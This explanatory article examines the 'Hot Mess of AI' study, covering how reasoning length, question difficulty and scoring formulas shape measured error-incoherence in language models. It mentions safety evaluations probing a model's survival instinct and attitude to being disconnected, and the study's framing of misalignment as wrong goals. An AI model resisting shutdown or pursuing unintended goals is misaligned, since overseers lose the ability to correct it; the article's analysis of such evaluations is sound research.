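# Task difficulty and model inconsistency: what it means when longer reasoning goes with more varied answers

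## Why hard questions, long reasoning and varying answers go together

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next set of probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Researchers measure the trace's length in tokens, or in actions if the model is an agent that runs commands and edits files.

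Traces can run very long, and they differ in length even when the question and the settings stay the same. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, ran four open reasoning models 20 times on every question of four benchmarks. One of them, the mid-sized R1-32B, used about 5,900 tokens in a typical attempt at a science question and about 11,200 in a typical attempt at a competition mathematics question. The shortest of its 20 attempts at each mathematics question averaged about 5,800 tokens, and the longest averaged about 19,200. A claim about the effects of "longer reasoning" could therefore refer to differences between questions or between attempts at the same question.

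Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* that models' errors vary more between attempts as reasoning gets longer. They inferred that failures of advanced systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The obvious alternative explanation for the finding is that hard questions cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistency, and that neither has much effect on the other.

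### Repeated attempts and the success rate

Attempts differ mainly because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and one different word early on can change the rest of the trace. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness.

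Small differences can remain even then. Computers round the results of their additions, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and the hardware may change that order when it processes a request together with others. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a discrepancy in the last bit can reverse the order of two tokens that are nearly tied for first place. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the top token changes from "eggs" to "butter", after which the two texts may have little in common.

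Suppose a model makes n attempts at a question and gets c of them right. The fraction c/n estimates its success rate, p, which is the fraction it would get right over unlimited attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call p "expected accuracy". The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.6 and 30 attempts it is about 0.09, so 18 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.4 and 0.8. Even 30 failures out of 30 don't show that a question is beyond the model, since a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent will fail 30 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time. For this reason Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats repeated runs as giving a useful lower bound, but no useful upper bound, on the share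 of problems a model can ever solve.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to model testing, splits the score on a question into a fixed mean and a random part that averages zero. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the mean is p, the probability of a right answer, and the random part has variance p(1 − p). That variance peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls on either side. A question with p = 0.05 has the same variance as one with p = 0.95, because a model that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. So harder questions have more variance only until p falls to one half. Ye notes that success rates on benchmarks cluster near 0 and 1, where the number of right answers hardly changes between runs.

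The 0-or-1 score also misses some variation in the answers. A model that alternates between two wrong answers scores zero every time. Its outcome variance, meaning how much the final answers differ across attempts, can be large even though the variance of its score is zero.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A numerical example shows how error divides into bias and variance. The right answer is 10, and in four attempts Model A answers 12, 14, 12 and 14. Its average is 13, so its bias, the error that remains however many attempts are averaged, is 3. Each answer is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The mean squared error is 10, which is the squared bias plus the variance (3² + 1). Model B answers 9, 11, 9 and 11. Its average is 10, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error of 1 is all variance.

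Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where the errors cancel out on average. It doesn't measure how large the error is. Model A has an error-incoherence of 0.1 and model B has the maximum of 1, even though B is a much better model.

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. On multiple-choice questions, they apply the same idea to the probabilities a model gives the options, using a formula suited to probabilities. Statisticians have traditionally used the decomposition to study how a model would change if it were retrained from scratch. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model, and the randomness comes from sampling tokens and, on some benchmarks, from randomly choosing the example questions in the prompt. They also assume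 that the answer key is correct. If it were wrong, a model's consistently right answers would count as bias.

### What could produce the pattern

Difficulty can make reasoning longer and answers more varied through separate processes, and either can happen without the other. On a hard question, the model's first approach often fails, and the trace grows while it tries a second one, checks it and backtracks. The model also reaches the right answer less reliably, so separate attempts produce different answers.

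There is evidence that harder problems go with both longer reasoning and more varied answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 500 problems from each of two collections of mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of other models that failed it. A model's solutions were longer on the harder problems, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 in the two collections. Its answers also varied more, with a correlation of 0.51 in both collections between difficulty and semantic entropy, which rises as a model spreads its attempts over more distinct answers. If difficulty were the only link between length and variation, a simple linear model would predict that their correlation in each collection is about the product of these two correlations, or 0.25 to 0.3. This estimate is rough because a noisy measure of difficulty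 makes the true links look weaker than they are.

Another possible explanation is the size of a question's solution space, meaning the set of answers that someone could plausibly argue for. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers may be hard for a model, but only one answer is defensible. When a model is asked which of four experiments is best designed, it could argue for several of them if it has room to make enough assumptions. The LessWrong forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that for many questions, a short chain of reasoning can justify fewer of the options than a long one can. If so, long reasoning would go with varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

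Length itself could also affect how much answers vary. Each additional token is another random draw, and Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up along a trajectory unless something corrects it. But the extra reasoning may itself correct it if the model uses it to check its work, so longer reasoning could increase variance, reduce it or have no effect. Causation could also run the other way within a single attempt, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may continue for longer as it tries to recover.

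Observations of accuracy don't settle this. Hassid and colleagues found that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that among attempts at the same question, shorter ones are more often right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy depends on length mainly for questions a model solves some of the time, and barely at all for easy or hopeless ones. The lengths weren't set experimentally in either case, so a trace could be long for reasons that also made it wrong.

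### A correlation with no effect behind it

An invented example shows how strongly difficulty alone can link longer reasoning to more varied answers. A model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Reasoning lengths for the easy questions are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 tokens, and the model's success rate on each is 0.95. For the hard questions, lengths are spread evenly between 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the success rate on each is 0.6. Within each type, length has no effect on the success rate.

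| Questions | Average length in tokens | Success rate | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, shorter half | 750 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Easy, longer half | 1,250 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Hard, shorter half | 7,000 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Hard, longer half | 9,000 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

By construction, lengthening the reasoning on an easy question doesn't change the variance of its answers. Yet across all 200 questions, the correlation between length and variance is about 0.97. A straight line through the pooled points rises by about 0.026 for every 1,000 tokens, so reading it as causal would wrongly predict that 7,000 more tokens of reasoning on an easy question would add about 0.18 to its variance.

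In this example, variance is higher on the hard questions than on the easy ones, but error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, falls from 0.95 on the easy questions to 0.6 on the hard ones. "More varied answers" and "more incoherent errors" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### Why the model's own success rate cannot serve as the control

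In the example, the illusion is easy to expose by looking at each type of question separately. With a real benchmark, somebody first has to decide which questions are hard, and the most convenient measure is the tested model's own record. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) formally defines a problem's difficulty as the probability that the model under test fails it. This definition is sensible for many purposes, but here it is circular.

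If difficulty means a low success rate p, then difficulty determines the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which is p(1 − p). Any two questions with p = 0.6 have a variance of 0.24, however long their reasoning traces are. Comparing only questions of equal p therefore removes every difference in variance. An analyst who does this will find no effect of length on variance, even if longer reasoning lowers the success rate and makes the answers less consistent.

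The circularity is slightly weaker for questions with more than two possible answers, because disagreement then also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. It still depends mostly on the success rate. Suppose the success rate, p, is 0.6 on a question with four options. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, two attempts picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time. If the wrong attempts are split equally among the three wrong options, the figure is 59 per cent.

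A measure of difficulty from outside the model would avoid this circularity. Bao and colleagues built one from a panel of eight models, leaving out the tested model each time so that its own successes could not affect the difficulty score. Among only the problems that the tested model had answered correctly, difficulty still correlated with longer solutions (0.54 on average) and more scattered answers (0.44 on average). So length and scatter follow something about the problem beyond whether the tested model got it right.

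Human ratings are another outside measure, but the panel's failure rates correlated with human-derived difficulty at only 0.35 in one collection and 0.54 in the other. Neither measure separates difficulty from a wide solution space, because a question with three defensible answers will also divide other models and people.

### Four readings of varying answers

If a study held difficulty fixed and the answers still varied, the variation could be at least four different things, and some would be much more worrying than others.

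The mildest explanation is appropriate uncertainty, where the model's information does not settle the question and so its answers vary. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, add that even a perfectly coherent model can give conflicting answers when a question has several reasonable readings (ambiguity) or when the model has no preference between the options it must choose from (indifference). They count a model that replies "unsure" every time as holding a single position. The same doubt can therefore produce high variance or none, depending on whether the format allows the model to express it. Appropriate uncertainty would be a more likely explanation if the model, when allowed to state probabilities, gave similar ones on every attempt and they matched how often each answer was right.

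Legitimate exploration means that the model tries different approaches to a problem, as a person might start with algebra on one attempt and a diagram on another. Traces would suggest this kind of exploration if they took different approaches, dropped the ones that failed and mostly reached the same answer.

In the "eggs" and "butter" case, rounding error in the hardware's arithmetic decides a near-tie between tokens. Rounding error is the likely cause when answers vary under greedy decoding but almost stop varying at higher numerical precision, as happened with 32-bit arithmetic in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

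The breakdown explanation, that the model loses track of the task, is the closest to the everyday meaning of "incoherent". Signs of breakdown would be reasoning traces that loop, contradict themselves or carry an early mistake uncorrected into the answer. Hassid and colleagues found that attempts still unfinished at the limit of 32,768 tokens were often endless loops, so they left these attempts out of their comparison.

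A single attempt can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a rounding difference may lead the model to switch to a different method, which a reader couldn't distinguish from exploration, and the new method may then end in a loop.

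## Sorting questions by reasoning length: the 2026 "Hot Mess" study

Hägele and colleagues did their experiments in summer 2025 through a research fellowship run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested models that can reason before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model each question many times and averaged the length of its reasoning on that question. They then sorted the questions by average length, divided them into equal-sized groups and calculated each group's error-incoherence. The groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence.

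### The tasks and the number of attempts

Hägele and colleagues used two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU for general knowledge. To test agents, they used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also used safety questions from a collection called Model-Written Evals, including questions about how a model would feel about being disconnected. They chose the collection's human-written questions because they expected them to be better than the model-written ones.

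The model attempted every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. On the safety questions and SWE-bench, it repeated the same task 30 times. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 questions from each MMLU category, or 5,700 in all.

To check that 30 attempts were enough, "Hot Mess" ran o3-mini 100 times on each GPQA question and recalculated the results from random subsets of the attempts. Average bias and variance across all questions stabilized at around 30 attempts. The values for individual questions did not necessarily stabilize, since further attempts can always produce a rare answer. The results are therefore more reliable for groups of questions than for any single question.

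### Turning answers into bias and variance

In the main results on the multiple-choice benchmarks, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models give a probability for every option. The error of an attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right option, so a confident wrong answer has a much larger error than a doubtful one. To find the bias, the researchers take the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across attempts, rescale these means to add up to 1, and calculate the error of that average prediction. The variance is the rest of the error, and it grows as the attempts move further from the average prediction.

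The table shows how this works for an invented question with two options. In every row the average prediction is 50 per cent for each option, so the bias is the same.

| Probability given to the right option | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every attempt | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 70% and 30% in turn | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 95% and 5% in turn | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.52 | 0.55 |

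A model that reports the same doubt on every attempt therefore has an error-incoherence of zero. Formatting errors were rare. Even o4-mini, which made the most, badly formatted fewer than 2 per cent of its outputs at its worst setting. The trends were similar when the models simply chose a letter.

SWE-bench needs a different calculation. Each task comes with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code, and an attempt scores 1 for each test its code passes and 0 for each it fails. The target is 1 on every test. Suppose a task has four tests and the agent makes 30 attempts. Two tests pass every time, one passes 15 times, and one never passes. The squared bias is the average of 0, 0, 0.25 and 1, which is 0.3125. Only the third test varies, with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 0.0625. The total error is 0.375 and the error-incoherence is about 0.17.

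For a single test with pass rate q, the error is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is q. A test that always fails adds only bias, while a working feature that the agent breaks once in 30 attempts adds almost only variance. If every test failed more often, error-incoherence would therefore go down.

An agent had at most 250 messages and one hour for each task. If it reached either limit, the researchers scored the attempt as though the agent had left the code unchanged, so two attempts that hit a limit in completely different ways received the same score. An agent that went round in circles until it hit a limit on every attempt at a task would have an error-incoherence of zero on that task, even though it had clearly broken down.

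The researchers asked the safety questions in the original multiple-choice format and in an open-ended format without the options. Open-ended replies have no answer key, so the researchers couldn't calculate bias. To measure variance, they removed the reasoning from each reply and passed the rest through an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The variance is the average squared distance of the 30 lists from their mean.

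### Results for each task

Hägele and colleagues published these trends as graphs without tables of values, so the trends' direction and relative steepness are clearer than their exact size. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with average reasoning length for all the models, though more steeply for some families than others. The lines for the different sizes of Qwen3 nearly coincided, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly. When the researchers used both reasoning length and model size to predict error-incoherence, length was the stronger predictor on both GPQA and MMLU.

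On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise. o4-mini's error-incoherence started higher and rose less. The trends looked similar whether the researchers measured length in actions, all output tokens or reasoning tokens alone. The reasoning-token count is less informative for Sonnet 4, because the testing software let it reason only before its first action.

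The multiple-choice safety questions gave noisier results. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the questions about a model's survival instinct and on several other sets, but the researchers left the sets with no noticeable trend out of their graphs. In the abstract, they say the pattern holds across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. A selection of graphs can't support that claim for these questions.

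For the open-ended versions, "Hot Mess" does show results for every set of questions. With a few exceptions, the replies varied more on questions where the model's output was longer. This evidence is harder to interpret, because two replies that take the same position in different words also count as different. The length measure also covered the model's whole output, including the reply, so a question that invites a long, discursive reply could score high on both length and variation, whatever happened in the reasoning.

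The researchers illustrate the inconsistency with a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose it because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it is an extreme case and doesn't show how inconsistent the model usually is.

### Why sorting by length cannot identify the cause

Accuracy fell as average reasoning length rose, for both the frontier models and Qwen3. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by length therefore also selects for difficulty, and call the resulting pattern "perhaps unsurprising". The one noticeable exception was o3-mini on SWE-bench, which succeeded more often on tasks where it took more actions. It did badly on the benchmark overall, and the researchers suggest that it scored better when it engaged more with a task.

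A mistake that a model repeats on every attempt counts as bias, not variance, so harder questions could just as well produce more consistent errors as more varied ones. Some readers thought the study's result was inevitable because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason to expect them to produce more misaligned goals. Their argument assumes that mistakes are always variance.

Difficulty can still explain the trend, depending on how errors are spread over the questions. In the earlier example, a model had a success rate of 0.95 on each of 100 easy questions, and its error-incoherence was 0.95. Suppose instead that it gets 95 questions right every time and the other five wrong every time. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, but its error-incoherence is zero. On 100 hard questions, each with a success rate of 0.6, its error-incoherence would be 0.6 on the same right-or-wrong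 score. If the model also reasons longer on the hard questions, sorting by length would show a clear rise in error-incoherence even though length had no effect on any answer.

There may be an ordinary reason the model always gets the five questions wrong, such as a trap in the question or a mistake in the answer key. When a model makes few errors, a handful of such questions can account for most of them.

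The study's separate graphs of bias and variance are compatible with this explanation. Both rose with reasoning length, and variance rose faster. The same happens in the invented example, where total squared bias rises from 5 on the easy questions to 16 on the hard ones, and total variance rises from 0 to 24.

The graphs are equally compatible with the other explanations, a wider solution space or an effect of length itself. Each group contains different questions, so difficulty, solution space and length can all change between groups, and the experiment has no comparison that changes only one of them. To better isolate the effect of length, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

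Sorting by length also reveals little about what kind of variation occurred. The trend persisted in the probability format, where models could express doubt, which is some evidence that their answers didn't vary only because they had to guess a letter. But an uncertain model may still report its uncertainty differently each time. Rounding error can't be separated from the other sources of variation, because the models sampled at random and, on GPQA and MMLU, the example questions also changed.

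In one analysis of the reasoning text, the researchers counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces relative to their length, as a rough sign that the model was backtracking or correcting itself. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher where "Wait" was more frequent, which could reflect excessive self-checking or harder questions.

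The study is also limited by the age of its models. The strongest systems now score close to the ceiling on GPQA, which leaves few errors to divide into bias and variance. If the experiment were repeated on them, any questions with faulty answer keys would account for more of the remaining error and could make the models look more consistent in their mistakes. A harder benchmark would give a better test.

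### Do larger models make more incoherent errors?

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on the same groups of questions. Accuracy improved with size, most quickly on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe that upward trend as noisy.

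A model's errors can become more incoherent even as it improves, if its bias falls faster than its variance. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.15 has less than half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.6. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, while variance fell more slowly on the harder ones.

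The researchers found the same pattern for Qwen3 on GPQA. They also tested Gemma3 and Llama3, two families of open models that reason step by step only when a prompt asks them to. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3.

"Hot Mess" offered two other kinds of evidence that more capable systems are less coherent. One was an experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. The other was a survey from a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, on what he called the hot mess theory of AI misalignment. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

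The survey participants judged a different kind of coherence, which was how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot with a small, similar group of people and reported that they often disagreed about which entities were coherent. He also pointed out that people might see a clever entity as incoherent because they don't understand its plans. The survey shows how these people understood intelligence and coherence, but it can't confirm a trend in the share of a language model's error that is variance.

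According to the study's original abstract, larger, more capable models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong writer RobertM called this technically true but selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were either more coherent than smaller ones or no different. He noted that error-incoherence for Gemma3 fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The upward slopes for Qwen3 looked to him like noise. He had no such complaint about reasoning length, and thought the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence increased with the length of the task.

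RobertM first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but softened this after another reader challenged it. One of the study's authors replied that the overall result depended on how you weighed the experiments, since the survey and the optimisation experiment both showed a clear increase in incoherence and only the language-model results were mixed. But the language-model results bear most directly on the claim, and they support the weaker conclusion that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent.

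### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The original paper called the measure "incoherence", without the prefix. RobertM argued that this encouraged readers to confuse a technical ratio with the everyday meaning of the word. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

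In their first reply, the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. They listed two other things that people might mean by coherence, neither of which their experiments had measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

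One of the authors later defended the measure in a reply, arguing that if a model had to pursue a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, it would be better for that goal to differ from one copy of the model to the next. Another reader objected that varied behaviour can be highly purposeful. The best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, so a player who followed it perfectly would still show a lot of variance.

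Hägele and colleagues then changed the term to "error incoherence" and toned down several claims. In the revised blog post, they describe the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent". They also say that errors are mostly variance on "long" tasks, instead of "complex" ones as in the original, and call this their most robust finding. The new wording is closer to what they measured, because they sorted questions by reasoning length and did not independently control for complexity in that experiment.

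The revisions kept some of what RobertM had criticised. In the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hägele and colleagues still say that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and they keep their prediction about industrial accidents. That prediction treats bias as a sign of a wrong goal, but as RobertM pointed out, bias can also come from a lack of ability. A model that makes the same chemistry mistake on every attempt at a GPQA question has a high bias on that question, but the mistake is not evidence about its goals.

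## Scoring the same answers with other measures

Error-incoherence depends on both the answers and how researchers score them. Hägele and colleagues calculated it with two formulas, one based on squared distances and one on logarithms, and reported similar trends for both. In an appendix to their study, Graham and colleagues re-scored the open models' answers with four simpler measures of inconsistency. By all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, even on hard questions where error-incoherence had risen with size. Most of this conflict comes from how the measures are calculated, as a few small examples can show.

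### The Brier score

The Brier score treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and adds up the squared differences between that list and the correct list. When a model answers with a single letter, its list has a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A right answer therefore has an error of 0, and a wrong answer has an error of 2 because the list is off by 1 at both the chosen option and the correct one.

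Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability p. Its average error is 2(1 − p), the sum of a squared bias of 2(1 − p)² and a variance of 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore p, the success rate, just as it was the pass rate for a single SWE-bench test.

Error-incoherence for a set of questions is the average of their success rates, weighted by error rate. If m is the accuracy on the whole set and s² is the variance of the success rates across questions, error-incoherence equals m − s²/(1 − m).

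Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores. A model that always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong has an s² of 0.24 and an error-incoherence of 0. A model with a success rate of 0.6 on all 100 questions has an s² of 0 and an error-incoherence of 0.6. Any other set of success rates that averages 0.6 gives values in between.

With more than two options, error-incoherence also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, because the Brier variance of single-letter answers is the probability that two attempts disagree. At a success rate of 0.6 on a four-option question, error-incoherence is 0.6 if all the wrong attempts choose the same option and 0.73 if they are split equally among the three wrong options.

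Error-incoherence rose as reasoning got longer, even though accuracy fell and, by the formula, a fall in accuracy alone would lower error-incoherence. So among the questions with longer reasoning, there must have been fewer that the model always got right or always got wrong, or the wrong answers must have been more scattered.

### The logarithmic score

The main multiple-choice results used a formula based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Because the formula uses logarithms, a wrong single-letter answer would have an infinite error, since it gives the right option a probability of zero. Hägele and colleagues avoided this by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling, which gives a wrong letter an error of about 27.6.

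This tiny number has a large effect on the average prediction, which is a geometric mean. If 6 attempts out of 10 choose A and 4 choose B, the geometric mean is about 10⁻⁴·⁸ for A and 10⁻⁷·² for B, so A's value is about 250 times as large. After rescaling, the average prediction gives the most common answer, A, 99.6 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent.

Graham and colleagues worked out how this affects the score. Let p_top be the fraction of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and p_correct the fraction that give the right answer. In units of 27.6, the error is 1 − p_correct, the bias is about p_top − p_correct, and the variance is about 1 − p_top. Error-incoherence is therefore about (1 − p_top)/(1 − p_correct).

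When the right answer is also the most common one, the two fractions are equal and the ratio is about 1, whether the model is right 60 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The model with a success rate of 0.6 on every question now has an error-incoherence of about 1, while the model that is always right on 60 questions and always wrong on 40 still has 0.

Graham and colleagues illustrated the problem by inventing four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scoring them with the code that the "Hot Mess" researchers released. The table gives their results for the logarithmic score. The other two columns follow from treating the same counts as probabilities.

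| Answers: A (right), B, C | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, Brier | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 | 67% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine is exactly as consistent as one that makes the same mistake eight times out of nine, yet their scores are near opposite ends of the scale. The scores differ because the ratio measures what kind of errors a model makes. The first model's rare errors are slips, while the second model's errors are nearly always the same mistake.

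By the logarithmic score, the model that answers at random is slightly less incoherent than the reliable model. The gap is wider by the Brier score, with an incoherence of 0.50 for the random model and 0.89 for the reliable one. So the odd rankings come from dividing variance by error as well as from the collapse.

### Re-scoring the models of different sizes

For a set of single-letter answers, the logarithmic version of error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. A question that a model always answers with the same wrong letter adds to the second number but not the first. Weak models have many such questions, which keeps their error-incoherence low. When a larger model solves these questions, the ratio goes up.

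Suppose a small model always fails 40 questions out of 100 and gets each of the other 60 right in 80 per cent of attempts. In a typical run, 12 of its answers differ from its usual answer and 52 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is about 0.23. A larger model always fails only 10 questions and gets each of the other 90 right in 90 per cent of attempts. In a typical run, 9 of its answers differ from its usual answer and 19 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is about 0.47. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high. The Brier version is also higher, at 0.43 compared with 0.18.

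Graham and colleagues compared error-incoherence with four measures that don't divide by the error. Suppose a model answers A, which is right, in 18 of 30 attempts, B in 9 and C in 3. Its flip rate, the share of attempts that differ from its most common answer, is 40 per cent. Its self-disagreement, the chance that two attempts differ, is about 54 per cent. The entropy of its answers is 0.90, where zero means they are all the same and 1.39 is the maximum for four options. These three measures don't depend on which answer is right. The fourth, the lapse rate, is how often a model fails a question it usually gets right, which here is also 40 per cent.

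The researchers applied the measures to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in every family. The same was true on GPQA, both on the full set and its hardest fifth.

These results are more compatible with "Hot Mess" than they first appear. Hägele and colleagues had already found that Qwen3's variance fell with size, but more slowly than its bias on the hardest questions. For single-letter answers, Brier variance and self-disagreement are the same quantity. Both sets of results can therefore be right, because a larger model may contradict itself less often while slips make up more of its remaining errors.

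Sohl-Dickstein had made a similar distinction in his reply to RobertM, before the re-scoring. He wrote that the measure concerned the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error or the consistency of a model's successful attempts. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce errors but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

That is a fair defence of the ratio as a description of errors, but it doesn't answer RobertM's objection to the word "incoherence". On the other side, Graham and colleagues describe "Hot Mess" as claiming that coherence gets worse with model size. That is a stronger claim than the one in the revised blog post, which calls the relationship "inconsistent".

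A model that is always right scores zero on all four alternative measures, so part of the decline in these scores reflects the larger models' better accuracy. A model could also lower its entropy by giving the same wrong answer more often. Comparing the smallest and largest models doesn't establish that the scores decline steadily across the sizes in between.

Formatting failures complicate the comparison for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, but not for Qwen3. When Gemma 3 or Llama 3 gave an unreadable answer, Hägele and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all the options. With four options, that replacement has a logarithmic error of 1.4, about 5 per cent of the error for a wrong letter. Its Brier error is 0.75, or 38 per cent of that for a wrong letter. The researchers attributed slight differences between the two scores on GPQA to these failures.

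A measure that avoids division by the error can still mislead if it depends on the number of attempts. Hägele and colleagues also found that a model changed its answer at least once on a large portion of the GPQA questions. But a model that departs from its usual answer in only 1 per cent of attempts has a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 30. Its flip rate would be about 1 per cent however many attempts it made.

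### What the re-scoring means for reasoning length

Graham and colleagues used reasoning length only to choose the hardest fifth of the questions, those on which the largest model in each family reasoned longest. They did not repeat the test of reasoning length, and their statement that most conventional measures show the opposite trend applies to model size.

Their explanation of the size trend doesn't apply to reasoning length either, because it relies on rising accuracy, and accuracy fell as reasoning got longer.

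The collapse onto the most common answer is a separate problem, and how much it matters depends on the experiment. In the main GPQA and MMLU results, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini stated a probability for each option. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70 per cent in 6 attempts out of 10 and 30 per cent in the other 4, the geometric mean is 54 per cent and error-incoherence is about 0.12. If the model had reported only its preferred letter each time, the same six-to-four split would have given an error-incoherence of almost 1.

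Stating probabilities doesn't always prevent the collapse, because the instructions allowed a model to give an option a probability of exactly zero. If that option is right, the attempt has an error of 27.6, about as much as 40 attempts combined that each gave it 50 per cent. A few overconfident attempts could therefore make up most of the total error for a group of questions.

The Brier score avoids this difficulty because an attempt's error can't exceed 2. Hägele and colleagues reported that error-incoherence on GPQA also rose with reasoning length under that score. On SWE-bench, they used squared differences between test results, which involve no logarithms. These are good reasons to think the trend with length isn't caused by the logarithmic formula.

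The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker. The models answered these with a single letter, and the published graphs use the logarithmic score. When a model usually gave the answer that the test's designers labelled as aligned, almost all its error on that question counted as variance, no matter how rarely it gave a different answer.

A third formula in "Hot Mess" comes closest to testing length with one of the alternative measures. It scores each attempt's error as 0 or 1. The bias on a question is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the fraction of attempts that give any other answer, which is the flip rate when answers are single letters.

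Hägele and colleagues did not use the 0-or-1 formula to calculate error-incoherence, because its parts don't add up properly across questions. Departing from a model's usual answer adds errors when that answer is right, but removes them when it is wrong and the question has only two options. They did graph the variance itself, which rose with reasoning length on GPQA. Because this variance isn't divided by the error, the result supports the claim that answers vary more on questions with longer reasoning, though difficulty could still be the reason.

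### How wrong answer keys become bias

The calculations in "Hot Mess" assume that every answer key is right, so when a key is wrong, a model's consistently correct answers count as bias.

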